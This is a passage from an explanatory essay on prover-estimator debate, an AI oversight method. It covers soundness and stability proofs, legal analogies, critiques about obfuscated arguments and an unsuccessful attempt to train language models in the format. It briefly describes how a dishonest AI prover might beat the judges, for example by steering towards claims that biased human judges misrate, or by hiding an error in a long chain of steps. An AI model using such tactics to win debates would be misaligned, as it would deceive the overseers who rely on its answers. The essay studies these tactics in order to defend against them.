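The promoter must now pick an estimate and show that 90% is wrong. Suppose he picks the number of diners on a Friday and says that 90% is too low, and a person decides whether the estimate is right. Nine times out of ten it is right, and he gains 0.1. One time in ten it is wrong, and he loses 0.9, so on average he gains nothing. If he says instead that 90% is too high, he loses 0.1 nine times and gains 0.9 once, which also averages zero. He can gain on average only if he knows something about the Friday figure that she does not.

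Splitting the argument again does not help the promoter. If he divides the Friday estimate into ten parts, she can spread her 10% doubt over them and give each a 1% chance of being the wrong one. He has no answer to this because he doesn't know where the flaw is, although the same ignorance used to protect him.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court spread blame over several companies in a comparable way. They had all sold a drug that was later shown to have caused a person's cancer, and nobody could determine which of them was responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the court used the companies' market shares to attribute liability when there was no better evidence.

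Courts and philosophers are usually wary of this reasoning. The encyclopedia discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bus runs a woman down and she can prove only that one company owns 80% of the buses in town. Most people think this should not be enough for her to win, although 80% is well above the threshold. The estimator's general doubt is easier to defend because the estimator uses it to resist a claim, more like a defendant who says the plaintiff has not proved her case than a plaintiff who relies on a statistic to win.

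The format also assigns the burden of proof differently from a lawsuit. A defendant can deny a claim without proving the opposite, but the prover has to support its answer whether that answer is yes or no. If the prover fails, it gets no reward, and nobody has to conclude that the opposite answer is true. A court has to decide for one of the parties, so it cannot leave the question open.

### What the proof guarantees

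Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the format has two properties, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the format does not reward false answers. For any dishonest prover, even one that obfuscates, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without using much more computing power than the prover. Completeness means that a prover with a correct answer earns at least a certain minimum, whatever the estimator does, if its argument is stable and it can divide that argument into subclaims that it knows how to answer.

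The minimum is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d sets the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. With ρ equal to 4 and d equal to 3, it is 1/256, or about 0.004. A prover that is right about only half its questions can earn at most half this minimum, plus a small margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. Developers could therefore judge from the prover's average score whether training had worked, though they would need many debates to detect such a small difference.

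Soundness holds on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win a particular debate. The bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few subclaims at a time.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to build one. Its procedure repeatedly corrects the estimator's probabilities by comparing them with the truth, which nobody knows in the cases that matter. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar.

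Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, pointed out another gap. Suppose the people who judge the last round always rate gloomy claims as improbable. The prover can then win by steering towards gloomy claims, because an estimator that predicts the bias will contradict its own earlier probabilities, and one that ignores it will lose the last round. Irving replied that systematic human error is a big issue for this whole family of methods, though some formats may withstand certain kinds of it. Jurors who have come to distrust all experts would be one source of such error.

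### Stability

In a stable argument, small errors in the subclaims barely affect the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance, ε, of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is then at most ρ times ε, no matter how the errors in different subclaims are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 60 of 90 studies appear to show that it does. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If exactly 15, picked at random, are wrong, the majority is overturned every time, and each of the 60 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. That is the smallest chance per study that makes the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most a 4% chance of being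 wrong.

A chain of twenty steps that must all hold has a ρ of 20. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two errors occur together, the chain fails 20% of the time. With a 5% chance for each step, it could fail every time. An error is easy to hide in such a chain because it can be in any of the steps.

The same question can have a stable or an unstable answer depending on the evidence. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a debater who says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the result, so an opponent would have to check them all.

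The faulty definition of stability in the early preprint limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given what is known about others. The corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability, which can be very different. For example, if two witnesses always lie together or tell the truth together, the second may have a 10% chance of lying overall but a 100% chance once we know that the first has lied.

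### Whether legal arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that ρ will be small wherever people reach the truth by adding up many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They offer no evidence about real lawsuits, and the claim is true of only some legal arguments.

It fits a homeowner who has six separate pieces of evidence. The plant's logs show a damaged tank, a driver saw a spill, two neighbours' wells contain the solvent, soil samples contain it too, the plant bought more solvent than it can account for, and a retired manager remembers complaints. Suppose she deserves to win as long as any four of the six hold up. At least three would have to fail for her to lose, so ρ is 2. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, her case has at most a 10% chance of failing. If the errors are independent, that chance is only about 0.2%.

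Having to prove several elements makes her case less stable. If she had to prove three elements, each with six pieces of evidence like these, ρ for the whole case would be 6. That is still small, which supports the suggestion that legal arguments can be stable even though the law requires proof of every element.

A hydrologist's calculation is different because every step has to be right. The solvent had to leak from the tank, get through the floor, reach the water table, flow through the gravel at a certain speed and meet no layer of clay on the way. A full report may contain dozens more steps. Much of the expert evidence in large cases has this form, including economists' damages models. This is also the kind of evidence in lawsuits that comes closest to an obfuscated argument, so the suggestion fails where it would be most useful.

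Witnesses who share a source create another problem. Suppose five people testify that the tank leaked, and the jury goes with the majority. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five heard about the leak from the same foreman, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. Their argument still satisfies the formal definition, since the error has not grown between the testimony and the conclusion, even though four of the five witnesses added no information.

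This matters because independent evidence is the best-understood way to make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims behind a conclusion have enough independent evidence, using a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann. They leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell that they are independent. Lawsuits give reason to doubt that people can. Meadow treated two deaths in one family as unrelated, and the silicosis claims looked like thousands of separate diagnoses until somebody noticed that the diagnoses came from twelve doctors.

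### True arguments that still lose

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In her view, the new format does not solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject honest arguments that look the same.

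She considered the stability requirement quite strong, because it rules out any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step. She also thought it was easy to find examples of things a system might know but have no short, stable argument for. Her example, which she credits to Christiano, is a system that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. Its knowledge might consist of many small patterns in how words occur together, and no handful of independent facts would show a person that a particular translation is right.

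Irving replied that he agreed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge in the paper that the format rejects true arguments when the prover can find only unstable ones, because it cannot distinguish these from false ones. They describe this as erring on the side of safety. They defend the format by arguing that a prover needs only one stable argument, even if every other argument for the same answer is unstable. The homeowner could drop the twenty-step calculation and rely on her six pieces of evidence. The researchers also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on the exact combination of many vague human judgements.

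That last point is persuasive for the restaurant plan but much less so for mathematics, where long chains of required steps are normal and often correct. The paper suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check for mathematical subclaims, and using the new format for the rest. The hydrologist's calculation needs every step, as a proof does, but its steps are measurements and judgements that no proof assistant can confirm.

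Jacob Pfau of UK AISI questioned whether Barnes was being too dismissive, since many people who worried about obfuscated arguments had not realised that the problem could be limited to completeness. This is a fair point, because an institution that sometimes rejects true answers is much safer than one that accepts false ones, provided that it does not need an answer to every question. Pfau also proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters who can see a textbook's proof of a theorem would argue about whether the proof uses a certain other theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof. The debaters would have to rely on their sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

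Li and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the corrected paper, show that there is a limit to how far a cleverer format could rescue the unstable arguments. They designed a simpler format in which the second debater may object that an argument is too sensitive, and the first then loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. If the first debater falsely says that two-thirds of the papers support a claim, at least a quarter of the papers it relies on must fail to support it. A paper picked at random from those it relies on will therefore be one of them at least a quarter of the time, even if the second debater doesn't know which they are.

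With three rounds of this kind, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates are enough to expose it with 95% probability. If each round involved 99 papers, reading everything would mean checking about 970,000 papers. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, a stronger guarantee than the earlier format gives.

Li and colleagues then prove that no format can do substantially better for such arguments if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions and recording their answers. For a chain of required steps, any such format must check a large share of the steps. Better rules of this kind therefore could not stop honest but unstable arguments from losing. They suggest that a method might get around this limit by using the second debater's own problem-solving ability, or some known structure in how people judge,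 but they do not have such a method.

### Trying it with real models

Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train language models in this format. They used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover defended an answer by dividing it into subclaims, the estimator assigned each one a probability, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. Both debaters started as copies of a small, one-billion-parameter language model.

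They trained the estimator after every batch of debates using the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. They trained the prover after every fifth batch, rewarding it for reaching correct answers and for pointing to subclaims that the estimator had misjudged.

The models learned very little. The estimator's score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator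 assigned probabilities near 50% throughout, even though its input included the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not reliably turn into behaviour that models can learn. They call this mismatch structural and not merely a result of their models' size, but their results do not establish that. A prover that cannot divide a claim sensibly cannot play the game, whatever the rewards, and one that has barely changed during training has had little chance to respond to incentives. Guan and Hou acknowledge that small models and shallow debates probably contributed to the failure.

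The experiment also differed from the theory in that the estimator learned from a judge who could label the subclaims true or false, which nobody can do in an obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure whether the estimator could handle them, and they recommend getting each part of the training to work before anyone tries this.

Their broader worry has some support from theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that there can be a winning honest strategy that the debaters are unable to find. In the paper's model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts, without ever seeing the true answers. The paper constructs cases in which two opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

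Lechner and colleagues also study judges who sometimes make mistakes. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, twenty wrong labels need not cause many more than twenty extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, they find cases where each wrong verdict causes several. If a learner would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge, twenty wrong verdicts can lead to on the order of two hundred. These are worst cases in a setting where the judge only says yes or no and the estimator's probabilities are not used, so they do not show that prover-estimator debate is unlearnable. But they suggest that larger models alone may not fix what went wrong for Guan and Hou, whose judge was also unreliable.
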